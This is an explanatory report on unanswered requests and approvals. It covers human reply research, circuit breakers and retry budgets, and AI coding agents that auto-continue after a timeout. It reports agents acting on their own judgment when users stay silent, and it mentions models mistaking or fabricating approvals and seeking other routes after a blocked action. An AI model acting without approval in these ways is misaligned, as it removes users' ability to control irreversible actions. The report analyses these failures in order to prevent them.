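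| Blair and colleagues, 50 recipients | 38% | 14% | 1% | over 99% |
| Barron and Yechiam, 5 recipients | 64% | 50% | 18% | 97% |

Every group was well above its break-even rate, so on these figures the fictitious students were more likely to get an answer by writing to several people. But at a reply rate of 14%, an email to 50 people gets seven replies when one was enough, and many of the other 43 people will have spent time reading it.

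These percentages include replies that came at any time, while an agent often needs one within an hour or a day. Blair and colleagues had no reliable way to measure how quickly people replied. They suspect that people who open a group email late are especially unlikely to answer, because they assume someone else already has. If so, sending a request to several people helps least when the quick repliers are all away, which is when the agent most needs a second person.

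Absences that people share raise the break-even rate as well. Suppose that two colleagues are in the same meeting 20% of the time, and that each answers within the hour 75% of the time otherwise. Each still answers 60% of requests overall, but the chance that at least one does is now

0.80 × (1 − 0.25²) = 0.75

instead of 84%. Sharing the request then pays only if each still answers at least 40% of the time. The agent can improve its chances by choosing two people who rarely attend the same meetings.

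### When people can see that nobody has answered

Research on emergencies uses the same two measures, and writers often confuse them. *Revisiting the issue of safety in numbers* (Stalder, 2008) reexamined Latané and Nida's 1981 review of bystander experiments. The data clearly showed that each person was less likely to help when others were present. Whether the victim was less likely to get help from anyone depended on what the bystanders knew about one another.

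In some of the experiments, participants knew that others were present but couldn't see how they reacted. Latané and Nida had reported no significant difference between groups and lone bystanders in these experiments. Stalder corrected a small error in their arithmetic and found that someone in a group helped 89% of the time and a lone bystander 82%, a significant difference. The 89% is an estimate. Each group had only one real participant, so Latané and Nida had used the formula above to calculate how often someone in a group of real participants would have helped.

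When bystanders could see or talk to each other, groups overall were less likely to help than lone bystanders, but the chance of help didn't fall steadily as groups grew. *Bystander Apathy* summarises a well-known experiment by Latané and Darley in which smoke came into a room from under the door. Of the people who were alone, 75% reported it, but someone reported it in only 38% of the groups of three. Of the participants who sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, 10% reported it. The break-even rate, at which three people acting independently would match one person alone, is 37% each. Three independent people would produce the groups' 38% if each reported the smoke only about 15% of the time.

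This is partly because people look to each other to judge whether something is wrong. If everyone else sits still, the smoke seems harmless. But seeing other people doesn't always have this effect. Philpot and colleagues (2020) studied security-camera footage of public conflicts and found that the more bystanders there were, the more likely it was that at least one would help.

Email is closer to the experiments in which people couldn't see each other. Stalder analysed the data from three online studies, including those of Barron and Yechiam and of Blair and colleagues, and found in each that as the group grew, each person became less likely to help but it became more likely that at least one person would. When a team chat shows that six people have read the agent's question and none has replied, the situation is more like the room with the smoke, and the six may conclude that the question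 isn't urgent. An agent can avoid this by messaging people individually, or by stating in a group message what will happen if nobody answers.

### When the answers differ

Two people may disagree, unlike two replicas of a database. For a simple fact, such as the library's web address, the agent can usually take the first reply and check it. But an approval is a judgment, so how the agent combines the answers affects what it does.

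Suppose that a request should be refused, and that each of two people wrongly approves such requests 5% of the time. If the agent acts on the first yes and ignores any refusal, the chance that at least one person wrongly approves is

1 − 0.95² = 9.75%

With five people, the chance is about 23%. This assumes that their mistakes are independent. If everyone misjudged the same requests, the chance would stay at 5%.

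Acting on the first yes favours the most permissive person. If one colleague wrongly approves 1% of such requests and another 9%, their average is 5%, but the chance that at least one of them wrongly approves a request is 9.9%, nearly all of it due to the second colleague. This happens even if the agent isn't seeking a lenient reviewer, as long as it keeps the request open after a refusal.

Taking the first answer, whether yes or no, removes this bias if the people are equally fast, but often they won't be. Someone who taps "yes" without opening the list of forty folders will answer before a colleague who reads it, so this rule can still favour the less careful person. A refusal may also arrive after the agent has acted on an approval. If the first colleague approves the deletion at 10:05 and the second replies at 10:10 that one folder contains evidence for a lawsuit, the second reply comes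 too late unless the agent can restore the files.

If one person refuses, the agent should treat the request as refused and stop asking the others. Asking a colleague after the owner of the files has said no is no better than asking the owner again until the answer changes. If two answers conflict before the agent has acted, it should leave the files alone and show each person what the other said. The agent also has to ask people who are entitled to decide. A colleague who happens to be free may know nothing about the files, and then a quick yes is worth very little.

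### Four ways to divide the responsibility

An agent can ask one named person, ask a second person only after a delay, require both to agree, or let one person claim the request. The table compares these options with the simplest shared request, in which the first yes counts. It uses the figures above. Within an hour, a person asked alone answers 60% of the time, and a person who shares the request answers 35% of the time. Each approves 5% of the requests that should be refused.

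| Method | Answer within an hour | People interrupted | Wrong approval if everyone asked answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people, first yes counts | 58% | 2 | 9.75% |
| One named person | 60% | 1 | 5% |
| Second person after an hour | 60%, rising to 84% after two hours | 1.4 on average | 5% |
| Both must agree | 12 to 36% | 2 | 0.25% |
| One person claims the request | 58% | 2 | 5% |

**Naming one person** is the method with the most evidence. Barron told Swearingen that the easiest way to prevent the diffusion of responsibility is to designate who has to respond, however many people receive the request. Markey's findings from chat rooms support this, and Fatkin found that requests on social media got more responses when they included a personal greeting. However, the request then depends entirely on one person, who may be on holiday.

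Sending two separate emails, as Barron suggests, would lead each person to answer like a lone recipient and give an 84% chance of a reply within the hour. But this works only while the recipients don't suspect that the agent has asked others. Once two colleagues discover that they have both spent ten minutes on the same question, each may start to assume that every message from the agent has also gone to someone else.

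**Asking a second person after a delay** is the human version of a hedged request. In the example, 40% of requests go to the second person, who can see that the first hasn't replied and that the agent is now waiting for them. The 84% figure is based on the assumption that the second person answers as readily as a lone recipient, and it excludes late replies from the first. This approach causes fewer interruptions, but the agent waits an extra hour on the requests that go to a second person. The agent should tell the first person that it has asked someone else, so they don't both work on the answer.

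**Requiring agreement** protects best against a mistaken yes, since the chance that two independent people both make one is 0.25%. It also blocks more good requests, because two people who each approve 90% of the requests that deserve it will both approve only 81%. Getting both answers within the hour is less likely too, at 36% if each person responds like a lone recipient and 12% if each responds at the shared rate. The true figure may be nearer 36%, because neither person can leave the decision to the other. That would fit the survey experiments, where everyone's answer counted and group size made no clear difference. The method suits actions that can't be undone and aren't urgent, such as deleting the only copy of the customer files.

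**Claiming a request** works much like a tied request. The agent sends the question to two people, and each copy has a button to claim it. When one person presses it, the request closes for the other and shows who has it. Similarly, in Google's system, the server that starts first cancels the other copy so that they don't both do the work. The agent also learns that someone has seen the question and intends to answer, which it normally can't tell from silence.

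Claiming a shared request gives it a named person, but each of the two people can still leave the claiming to the other. That is why the table gives no better chance of an answer than for an ordinary shared request. Making people more visible to each other might help. *Be aware to care* (Van Bommel, Van Prooijen and colleagues, 2012) found that the bystander effect in an online forum could reverse when cues such as a camera made people more aware of being seen. A list that shows who has claimed which requests might have a similar effect, though it could also encourage people to claim more than they have time to review. A claim therefore needs a timeout, after which the request reopens to the others.

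The two methods differ in how much work has been done on a copy before it is cancelled. A server can drop a request from its queue before doing any work on it, but a person has to look at the message to decide whether to claim it, and the notification has already interrupted them. Suppose that five people get a request that takes 20 seconds to read and another two minutes to decide. If all five decide, they spend nearly 12 minutes in total. If one person claims it and the other four stop after reading, the total is 3 minutes and 40 seconds. That is still longer than the 2 minutes and 20 seconds it would take if the agent had asked only one person, because the other four each spent 20 seconds reading.

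## Circuit breakers and retry budgets

Retries, hedged requests and reminders all give the recipient more work. If the recipient is slow because it is overloaded, they make the delay worse, so engineers limit them. A circuit breaker temporarily stops a program from calling a failing server. A retry budget limits the share of a program's traffic that can be retries.

### How retries keep an overload going

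Retries can keep a server overloaded after the original cause has passed. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter on running large services, gives the example of a server that can handle 10,000 requests a second and receives 10,100. It rejects 100, and the clients send those again a second later, along with 10,100 new ones. The retries accumulate, and the server may stay overloaded even if the clients go back to sending 9,000 new requests a second.

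Whether the server recovers depends on how much work it takes to reject a request. Suppose rejecting a request takes a fifth as much work as answering it, and clients retry every second until they succeed.

| Seconds of overload | Rejected per second | Answered per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 125 | 9,975 |
| 5 | 1,026 | 9,795 |
| 10 | 4,157 | 9,169 |
| 11 | 5,321 | 8,936 |
| 20 | 42,868 | 1,426 |

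If new requests fall to 9,000 a second after ten seconds, the server can answer slightly more than that and slowly works through the retries. If the drop comes one second later, the server can't keep up, and the retries keep growing even though the original cause has gone. After 20 seconds, new requests would have to fall below 1,426 a second for the server to recover. Real clients usually give up after a few attempts, which limits the growth.

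Retries multiply when several layers of software each retry a failed call, as in Amazon's five-layer example. In Google's example, a database is overloaded, and the backend, the frontend and the code in the user's browser each attempt a failing call up to four times. One click can cause 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 calls to the database.

### Metastable failures

Bronson and colleagues (2021) named this kind of failure in *Metastable failures in distributed systems*. They distinguish three states. In the stable state, the load is low enough for the system to recover from a temporary overload. In the vulnerable state, the system handles its load as long as nothing disturbs it. A trigger, such as a burst of traffic or a faulty update, can push a vulnerable system into the third state, metastable failure, in which a feedback loop keeps it overloaded after the trigger has gone. Brooker (2021) quotes their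 view that the root cause is the loop and not the trigger, because many triggers can lead to the same failure.

Operators often choose the vulnerable state because it is cheaper. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) describes a database that can handle 300 requests a second. If a cache answers 90% of requests, the service can accept 3,000 a second. But if the cache fails, the database gets ten times as many requests as it can handle.

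Huang and colleagues studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, 21 of them from public incident reports. Retries sustained 11 of those 21. The outages lasted up to 73 hours, and in more than 55% of the cases engineers had to reduce the load directly, for example by rejecting requests.

The 52% is a share of metastable failures, not of all outages. The researchers searched over 600 incident reports, according to slides by Huang (2022), so no more than about 3.5% yielded a case. They also looked for retries as one of the signs of a metastable failure, which may have raised the 52%. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) point out that retries and similar mechanisms deal with the vast majority of failures and metastable ones are rare. A program that never retried would therefore avoid a rare, serious failure but have many small ones.

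### The AWS outage of October 2025

Late on 19 October 2025, AWS had an outage that affected ChatGPT, Snapchat, Venmo and many other services, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hours-long AWS outage takes numerous services offline* (2025). AWS's own *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* shows how repeated attempts prolonged part of the outage.

At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, a bug in an automated system deleted the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use. Engineers restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m., but EC2, which rents out virtual machines, still couldn't start new ones. Its management software keeps a lease on each physical server, a temporary record that it renews by checking the server every few minutes. The checks needed DynamoDB, so the leases gradually expired during the outage.

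When DynamoDB came back, the software tried to renew all the expired leases. There were so many that the work timed out before it finished, and the software queued new attempts. AWS describes the result as "congestive collapse". The engineers had no established procedure for it and tried several remedies before they limited incoming work and began restarting selected machines at 4:14 a.m. The restarts emptied the queues, and by 5:28 a.m. all the leases were back.

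A backlog of network settings then delayed new virtual machines until 10:36 a.m., and EC2 did not fully recover until 1:50 p.m., more than eleven hours after the original fault was fixed. The collapse fits the definition of a metastable failure because it continued after its trigger was gone, until engineers reduced the load. AWS has since said it will limit incoming work in the network settings system based on queue length.

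### How a circuit breaker works

A circuit breaker is a component between a program and the server it calls. According to Unseel, a website about software patterns, Michael Nygard's book *Release It!* popularised the idea in 2007, and the Netflix library Hystrix made it famous in 2012. A circuit breaker's states are named after those of an electrical circuit, which carries current when it is closed.

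- **Closed:** calls go through, and the breaker records how many fail.
- **Open:** the breaker rejects every call immediately, without contacting the server.
- **Half-open:** after a pause, the breaker lets one call through as a test. If it succeeds, the breaker closes. If it fails, the breaker stays open for another pause.

By default, Hystrix opens the breaker if the program has made at least 20 requests in ten seconds and at least 50% of them have failed, according to the source code on yawk.at. It then waits five seconds before allowing a test request. eBay's *Application Resiliency Using Netflix Hystrix* describes the same three states in a system built on the library.

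Suppose the web shop's program sends the database four requests a second, and the database starts to fail all of them. After five seconds, 20 of the last 40 requests have failed and the breaker opens. The breaker then lets through one test call about every five seconds. If the failure lasts a minute, the database gets about 30 calls instead of 240.

The breaker also protects the program that makes the calls. Google describes a service that can work on 1,000 requests at a time. It receives 1,000 a second and each takes a tenth of a second, so normally only 100 are in progress. Then 5% of the requests start to hang, each for 100 seconds until it times out, so the service would need capacity for 5,000 hanging requests alone. It can now handle only about 20% of its traffic, although 95% of the requests would have worked. If the service rejected the hanging requests immediately, it would have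 room for the rest.

A Hystrix breaker with default settings wouldn't help in that case, because 5% is far below its threshold. If 60% of the requests failed because part of the data was unavailable, the breaker would open and also block the 40% that could have succeeded. A separate breaker for each part of the data avoids this, but each breaker then has fewer requests from which to estimate the failure rate. Brooker (2022) answers the question in his title, *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?*, with "Maybe", and says that engineers first need to know which problem they are trying to solve.

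Hystrix is now out of date, and Mishra calls Resilience4j its standard replacement for Java programs. Apache Camel's *Resilience4j Configuration* shows that this library also opens the circuit when the failure rate reaches a set percentage. Mishra recommends a minimum of five to ten calls before the breaker calculates a rate. A lower minimum lets a single failure open the breaker, while a higher one makes it slow to react when there are few calls.

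Automatic protection can also respond to false signs of failure. During the October outage, AWS's load balancers, which distribute traffic among servers, tested new servers before those servers had received their network settings. Healthy servers failed the tests, so the system removed working capacity. Engineers had to switch off the automatic removal. AWS plans to limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove.

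### Retry budgets and throttling

A circuit breaker stops all traffic, while a retry budget limits only retries. Google's *Handling Overload* describes two budgets. The first limits each request to three attempts, because if all three reach overloaded servers, most of the other servers are probably overloaded too. The second allows each client to retry only while retries make up less than 10% of its requests.

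The first budget alone would still let traffic nearly triple when most requests fail, but with the second, traffic grows to only about 1.1 times its normal level. If the three layers in the example above each kept to a 10% budget, the database would get about 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.33 times its normal load, instead of up to 64 times. Like Amazon, Google lets only one layer retry, the one directly above the failure. When that layer gives up, it passes on the error "overloaded; don't retry" so that the layers above don't retry.

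Even first attempts can be too many if rejecting them takes a lot of work. Google therefore has clients hold back some of their own requests, which it calls client-side throttling. Each client counts how many requests its application tried to make in the last two minutes and how many the server accepted. Apache Beam's *Source code for apache_beam.io.components.adaptive_throttler* contains the formula for the probability that the client refuses a new request itself, without sending it:

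max(0, (requests − K × accepts) / (requests + 1))

K determines how many rejections the client tolerates before it begins to hold back. With 100 requests, 30 accepts and K = 2, the probability is

(100 − 2 × 30) / 101 = 40 / 101 ≈ 40%

If the application keeps trying to make 100 requests in each two-minute period, the client sends about 60, of which the server accepts 30 and rejects 30. With K = 1.1, the probability rises to 66%, so the client sends about 34 requests and the server rejects about four. Google generally prefers K = 2, because a client that sends more requests finds out sooner when the server has recovered.

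A Hystrix breaker with the default settings would stay closed here, because 100 requests in two minutes is only about eight every ten seconds. If the program made 100 requests in ten seconds and 70% failed, the breaker would open. The program would then send nothing for five seconds, although the server could have handled some of its requests. Throttling also needs no separate test call. The 1 in the denominator keeps the probability of refusal below 100%, so the client still sends an occasional request even if the server has accepted none. *Admission Control* documents a filter that uses Google's method in Envoy, a program that passes traffic between services.

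Google warns that throttling may work poorly for clients that send requests only rarely, because they have too little recent information about the server.

### Sending the deadline with the request

An overloaded server can spend much of its time on requests whose senders have stopped waiting. Those senders may also have retried, which puts the server further behind.

Deadline propagation prevents some of this waste. The first program sets a deadline, and every program that passes the work on also sends the time remaining. In Google's example, server A allows 30 seconds and works for seven before it calls server B, so it gives B 23 seconds. B works for four seconds and gives server C 19. If the time runs out while the request is in C's queue, C can discard it.

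Without propagation, each server might set its own limit. Suppose A gives B ten seconds, and B is busy for the first eight, then gives C a fixed limit of 20 seconds. C takes the request from its queue five seconds later. Under its limit, C has 15 seconds left, but A timed out three seconds ago.

Servers can pass on cancellations in the same way. When a program cancels the slower copy of a hedged request, the server working on that copy can also cancel any calls it has made to other servers.

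### The dispute over fallbacks

When an open breaker blocks a call, the program can report an error or use a fallback, which is a different way to get the same result. Amazon's engineers almost never use fallbacks, and AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* explains why with an outage from around 2001.

Amazon's website began showing the current shipping speed for every product. The database that held the speeds was too small for the website's traffic, so each web server cached recent answers and queried the database directly only if the cache failed. This worked for months. Then all the caches failed at about the same time, every web server queried the database, and the database locked up. The whole website went down because its programs were waiting for replies, and Amazon's warehouses stopped working worldwide because they used the same database. Without the fallback to the database,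 customers would have seen pages with no shipping speeds.

AWS argues that fallbacks are hard to test because engineers can't easily reproduce the conditions that trigger them. A bug in a fallback can go unnoticed for years and then appear during an outage. The fallback is also usually worse than the normal method in some way, or the program would always use it. AWS prefers to make the normal method more reliable or return the error to the caller.

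AWS had designed its customer support site to bypass a component with account data if requests to it failed. In the October outage, the component returned invalid answers instead, so the site didn't bypass it and customers couldn't get to their support cases.

These cases are good evidence of what can go wrong, but not of how often it does, because a fallback that takes down a website is more likely to be written up than one that works.

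Some fallbacks are unavoidable. AWS gives the example of an airport whose display boards fail. Staff have to write the flights on whiteboards, even if that works badly, because passengers still need to find their gates. Google recommends that overloaded services return simpler results, for example by searching only part of the data. Like AWS, it worries about code that rarely runs, and it suggests keeping a few servers close to overload so that engineers can see whether the simpler mode works. AWS similarly advises using any essential fallback as often as possible in normal operation.

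The two companies therefore disagree less than Amazon's general rule suggests. The 2001 fallback was particularly dangerous because it sent more work to a database already known to be too small. Leaving the shipping speeds off the page would also have been a response to the failed cache, without adding load elsewhere.

When someone doesn't answer, an agent usually falls back on a deputy. If the owner of the old customer files never answers, the agent may ask a colleague who has never handled its requests and doesn't know which files matter. Following AWS's advice, the agent could regularly send the deputy a few routine questions that the deputy is entitled to decide. This takes some of the deputy's time, but it reveals missing access rights or knowledge before an urgent question comes up.

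### Overloaded people can answer quickly

Circuit breakers and throttling detect trouble from errors, rejections or delays. An overloaded server usually produces at least one of these, but an overloaded person may instead start approving everything without reading it. In Anthropic's experiment with a planted dangerous command, only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. A circuit breaker would have counted the other testers' answers as successes.

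Throttling would have the same flaw. If a person taps "yes" to all 100 requests, the formula gives a refusal probability of zero and the agent keeps asking at full speed. Response times can also mislead, because a person who has stopped reading the requests answers faster than one who checks each folder. A very fast answer to a long question is only a weak warning sign, because the person may have already known the answer.

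The agent therefore has to limit its questions before it sees signs of trouble. It can cap the number of open questions per person, just as a server can reject new requests when it has too many in progress. With a cap of five, a sixth question waits until the person answers one of the first five or one expires. If a hundred agents work for the same person, they need to share one cap, because even a cap of one question per agent would allow a hundred. Google's systems drop the least important requests first when a server is overloaded, and agents could also rank their questions by importance.

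A cap of five open questions wouldn't limit how many questions someone gets if they approve each one within three seconds, because they would never have five open at once. A second limit on questions per day would restrict the total.

Reminders also need a budget to limit their total number, because doubling the wait only limits the reminders about each question. Google's figure of 10% would allow one reminder for about every ten questions, which may be too few for a person who often misses messages. The right figure depends on how many extra answers the reminders bring and how much they annoy the person, and Google's experience with servers is little help in estimating either.

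### Expiry dates and a single test question

Deadline propagation works well for agents that wait on people. If an agent needs a decision by 5 p.m., it should say so in the question and withdraw the question at that time. A helper agent that passes the question on an hour later should keep the 5 p.m. deadline instead of giving the person a full day. This keeps the person from spending time on a decision that no longer matters.

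An expiry date also prevents an old approval from applying to a new situation. Suppose the agent asks on Monday whether it may delete the forty folders, and a lawyer puts evidence in one of them on Wednesday. If the owner approves the deletion on Thursday, the approval covers the folders as they were on Monday. The agent should check whether the folders have changed and ask again if they have. After the expiry date, it shouldn't act on the approval even if the folders haven't changed.

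Pausing and then sending one test also works with people, but with very different settings. No one should get 20 questions in ten seconds, so a breaker for a person has to act on a handful of unanswered ones. Suppose someone normally answers 60% of questions within an hour. If the breaker opens after three in a row go unanswered for that long, any given three questions have a 6.4% chance (0.4³) of opening it even if nothing has changed. Requiring five in a row lowers the chance to about 1%, but gives the person two more messages to deal with. These figures assume that the questions are independent, but three sent during the same meeting are closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

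After the breaker opens, the agent might wait until the next working morning before trying the person again, since five seconds would be far too short. It should test with its most important open question, because "Are you there?" would use up the person's attention without settling anything. If the person answers, the agent can send its other questions gradually, within the cap.

The agent may not need to send a test question to find out whether the person is back. A program has to test a server with a new call because an open breaker cuts off all contact between them. The agent's earlier questions, however, stay in the person's inbox. If the person answers one during the pause, the agent knows they are back and can close the breaker early.

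### An open breaker doesn't grant permission

When a circuit breaker is open, software often returns a default answer. Spring Cloud's *Circuit Breaker*, a guide for Java developers, explains how to supply this fallback. The default may be harmless if the call is for a shipping speed. But if the call is for permission to delete files, a default of "yes" would let the agent delete them.

An approval check fails open if the action goes ahead without an answer, and fails closed if the action doesn't go ahead. Failing open is sometimes reasonable. AWS designed its support site to let customers in even when their account data is unavailable, because they need support most during an outage. Wrongly letting someone in can usually be corrected later, unlike deleting the only copy of a file.

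Failing open would also reward an agent for asking too much. If five unanswered questions opened the breaker and an open breaker counted as approval, an agent could get permission for anything by asking questions faster than the person could answer. It could also do this unintentionally if a fault made it repeat the same question, and the check would then be removed just when the agent was malfunctioning.

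The breaker should therefore control only whether the agent sends another question. A separate check should require a valid approval before the deletion, whatever state the breaker is in. The drawback is that a person who is away for a week can delay the work by a week. If the disk will be full on Friday, the agent can ask someone else who is entitled to decide, or stop saving new files to that disk, but it must leave the forty folders in place until someone approves the deletion.

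## What AI agents do when a question or approval goes unanswered

On 1 July 2026, Anthropic added a timer to Claude Code, its coding agent. If the agent asked the user a question and got no answer within 60 seconds, it made the choice itself and carried on. Two days later, after many complaints, the company switched the timer off by default. Cursor and Codex, two other coding agents, have had similar timers.

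### Claude Code's 60-second timer

Claude Code asks questions through a tool called AskUserQuestion, which shows the user a short list of options. Anthropic's release notes for the version with the timer, *v2.1.198*, list more than 30 changes but not the timer. Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.198* (2026), a third-party description of the same release, lists new settings for an "AFK" (away from keyboard) countdown and timeout.

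The developer Olaf Alders analysed the program's code and published his findings on 17 July. According to the summary in nocode.tech's *Claude Code Just Auto-Approved Actions While You Were AFK* (2026), a question looked normal for 40 seconds, then showed a countdown for the last 20. If the user had answered only some parts of a question, the timer submitted those answers and the model guessed the rest. The timer didn't apply when Claude Code asked for permission to use a tool or for approval of a plan.

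Reports differ on what the model received when the time ran out. Tsukuboshi (2026), in *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)*, described the timer as adopting the preselected option. But the code that Alders examined contains a message to the model with the number of seconds without a response and a note that the user may be away. The message ends with "Proceed using your best judgment based on the context so far." The code is better evidence than the screen, which would look the same either way whenever the model chose the preselected option. The model therefore probably received no answer and made the decision itself. This gave the user less control than a preselected option would have, because nobody could tell in advance what the model would choose.

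On 2 July, Aleksey Nogin reported the behaviour as issue 73125 on GitHub, where Anthropic collects fault reports for Claude Code. Within an hour, another user had found an undocumented setting that controlled the timer. The issue drew 143 comments. On 3 July, in version 2.1.200, Anthropic changed the questions so that they "no longer auto-continue by default". Users can instead choose a timeout of 60 seconds, five minutes or ten minutes.

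Some people encountered the timer even after the change. *Make Claude Code wait for your answer again* (2026), a blog post of 9 July, describes the agent answering its own question three times in one session while the user was still thinking. The post is dated six days after the change, so the user was probably running an older version.

### Why Anthropic added it

Thariq, the Anthropic developer who made both the question tool and the timer, explained on Hacker News that he added the timer because users had complained that a question could unexpectedly block a long job. Colleagues who tried it liked it, but he wrote that it should have been optional from the start and included in the changelog. Alders replied that he had run into the same problem when he left the agent to work for hours and came back to find that it had asked a question early on and done nothing since.

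Both sides agreed that an unanswered question can waste an evening, but they disagreed about what 60 seconds of silence means. In the discussion of Thariq's post, one user described looking up the answer in the product's documentation on a second screen, then turning back to find that the agent had moved on. Sixty seconds is also half the most common reply time in the Yahoo email study, and those replies came from people who had no folder or design to inspect first. The timer expired whether the user was away or working on the answer. It was also the same for every user and every question, while even TCP's timer adapts to the connection.

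Claude Code waited longer for a stalled model reply than for a person's answer. According to the product's changelog (Anthropic, 2026), from 29 June the agent waited five minutes when a model's reply stopped arriving, then tried again. Two days later, it waited one minute for a person to answer and didn't ask again.

Since an earlier change on 28 May, Claude Code had reserved its multiple-choice questions for decisions that the model "genuinely cannot make itself". If that change worked as intended, the timer returned those same decisions to the model after a minute without an answer.

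There were ways to deal with blocked jobs without deciding for the user. The July release that introduced the timer also added notifications for background sessions that need an answer. On 11 July, Anthropic changed the list of sessions to show a blocked session's question first, and how long it had been waiting. A user can also announce an absence, so that the agent doesn't have to infer it from silence. One Hacker News user reported good results from telling the agent to work alone for two hours while the user made dinner.

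### Questions that had become safety checks

Thariq wrote that he had not really intended the question tool as a "safety gate", but that it had become one for some users. The exemption for permission prompts protected only people who still received those prompts. Many had switched them off or approved whole groups of commands in advance. For them, a question such as "staging or production?" could be the last chance to stop the agent from changing the live website instead of the test copy.

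Some commenters saw nothing wrong with the timer. One argued that the models are good enough to choose an option and that users can correct the result later, which makes it easier to run many agents at once. Another said that nobody should rely on a model to ask, because it may decide not to, and that protection should come from external limits on what the agent can do.

The second argument is right about where the protection should come from, but it doesn't justify the timer. The agent's question may concern a risk that no fixed rule covers, and that warning is lost if the agent continues after a minute without an answer. The argument about later corrections holds only if the agent's work can be undone. One user worried that the agent might overwrite edits not saved in version control, which keeps earlier versions of files. Another replied that he had rebuilt lost files from the agent's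 conversation history, but that doesn't help if the agent has changed a remote server or sent an email.

Permission prompts have protected fewer people since 14 August, when Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode, an automated check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for another way to do the task. With fewer permission prompts, the agent's own questions make up a larger share of the times it consults a person.

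One commenter argued that the tool handled requests for permission, missing information and preferences, and that these shouldn't share one timeout. This distinction would have prevented much of the dispute. If the agent asks which of two button colours the user prefers, a wrong guess does little harm. If it needs the name of the customer whose record it should correct, it can't work that out by judgment. If it asks whether it may delete something, only someone entitled to decide can answer. Another commenter noted that the model had no way to mark a question as serious, so the same timeout applied to all three.

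### Timers in Cursor and Codex

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent. When one of the agent's questions timed out, the model received the same result as if the user had deliberately skipped it. A report on Cursor's user forum, *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior*, also says that an answer sent after the timeout never reached the model, and that the chat could then remain stuck. The user who posted it asked Cursor to accept late answers, or at least tell users that their answers had not been sent, and to let people switch the timer off. Cursor's staff said the 15 June version contained a change, but a user found the problem only partly fixed.

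Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can put a time limit on a question it asks the user. *Codex Auto-Answers Questions?* (Mercer, 2026) describes an optional field in the agent's question tool called autoResolutionMs. If the model sets it, the program that displays the question may close it after that many milliseconds, even if the user hasn't answered. A value of 60,000 gives the user one minute.

Setting a time limit for each question is better in principle than using one limit for all. The model could allow a minute for a choice of colour and set no limit for a deletion. But the model, which is trying to finish the task, then decides how long the person has to object, and it can misjudge which questions are serious. The program that displays the question could prevent this by ignoring the model's time limit whenever the action can't be undone.

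Users who want Codex to wait have to work around the field. Mercer recommends a standing instruction telling the model to leave it out. The model may not always follow that instruction, so if a countdown still appears, a small program can delete the field before the question reaches the screen. On 31 July, a request for an off switch was still open in OpenAI's list of issues. A Hacker News commenter claimed that OpenAI had refused to provide one and that some users had added one to their own copies of the open-source program.

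### No answer is different from "no"

When an agent asks a person a question through a tool, the tool returns a result to the model. The model can't see the person, so it depends on this result to find out what happened. If the software returns the same result for silence and for a refusal, the model can't tell them apart.

This kind of mix-up has taken several forms. Cursor treated silence as a deliberate skip. OrchestKit, a set of add-ons for Claude Code, describes a probable input fault that had the opposite effect to Anthropic's timer. The question menu failed, and the add-on abandoned its task after receiving the message "User declined to answer questions", although the user had not declined. Several people in the discussion with Thariq reported that when they clicked on the window to bring it to the front, Claude Code took the click as a choice. Anthropic had made the menus respond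 to mouse clicks on 23 June and added a way to switch this off three days later.

If an agent takes silence for a refusal, it drops work that the person may have wanted, but the person can start it again. If it takes a refusal for silence and has instructions to use its judgment, it may do exactly what the person forbade. A refusal should also stop the agent from reaching the same result by another route, such as emptying a table it was told not to delete. An agent that gets no answer hasn't been forbidden to act, but it still doesn't have permission.

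An agent that wants to delete an old database table needs at least the following values.

| Return value | What happened | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | The person agreed to this deletion | Checks that the table hasn't changed, then deletes it |
| Refused | The person said no | Keeps the table and closes the question |
| Left to the agent | The person chose to let the agent decide | Decides, within the limits the person has set |
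| No response | The question was on the screen, but no answer came in time | Keeps the table and leaves the question open |
| Not delivered | The software couldn't show the question | Keeps the table and tries another channel |
| Expired | The deadline for the decision has passed | Keeps the table and ignores a late yes |

The interface needs a separate button for "left to the agent". Without one, a person who has no preference about a design can only skip the question, and the model has to infer whether the skip means "you choose" or "don't do this". The software must also be able to change a "no response" status when a late answer arrives. It should record the answer and interrupt the agent if the answer conflicts with the agent's current work.

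A language model reads instructions, tool results and earlier messages as one long text. Unlike an ordinary program, it can mistake another program's message for the user's, or write an approval itself and later treat it as real. On 8 July, Anthropic began to state in notifications about background tasks that no human input had occurred, to stop Claude Code from acting on fabricated approvals. A month earlier, it had made sessions refuse permission requests that another session passed on in the user's name. Since 9 November, Claude Code has also rejected an answer from a program that embeds it if the program sets afkTimeoutMs, the undocumented field for dialogs that the timer has closed.

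These labels make a mistake less likely, but the model can fail to use them, so a deletion still needs a separate check for a recorded approval.

### How long different gates wait

An approval gate is a point where an agent must wait for someone to agree before continuing. According to Anthropic's documentation, permission requests and questions in applications built with Claude Code's developer kit both pause the agent until the application returns a response. The application's developer therefore chooses the timer and the timeout action. Claude Code itself has used several combinations of the two in 2026.

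| Claude Code's request | How long it waits | Timeout action |
|---|---|---|
| Question, 1 to 3 July | 60 seconds | Proceed without a reply |
| Question, default since 3 July | Until the user answers | Hold |
| Question, optional timer | 60 seconds, 5 minutes or 10 minutes | Proceed without a reply |
| Permission prompt | Until the user answers | Hold |
| Permission prompt from a background helper agent, before 22 June | Not at all | Cancel the action |
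| Permission prompt with the setting denyInsteadOfPrompting | Not at all | Cancel the action and go on with the task |

The last setting, which Anthropic added on 6 November, suits a job that runs when nobody is there to answer. The agent finds out immediately that it can't take the action and does what it can without it. For background helpers, however, Anthropic stopped rejecting requests automatically and began to show them in the main session, where a user may be present to give a useful answer that an immediate rejection would lose.

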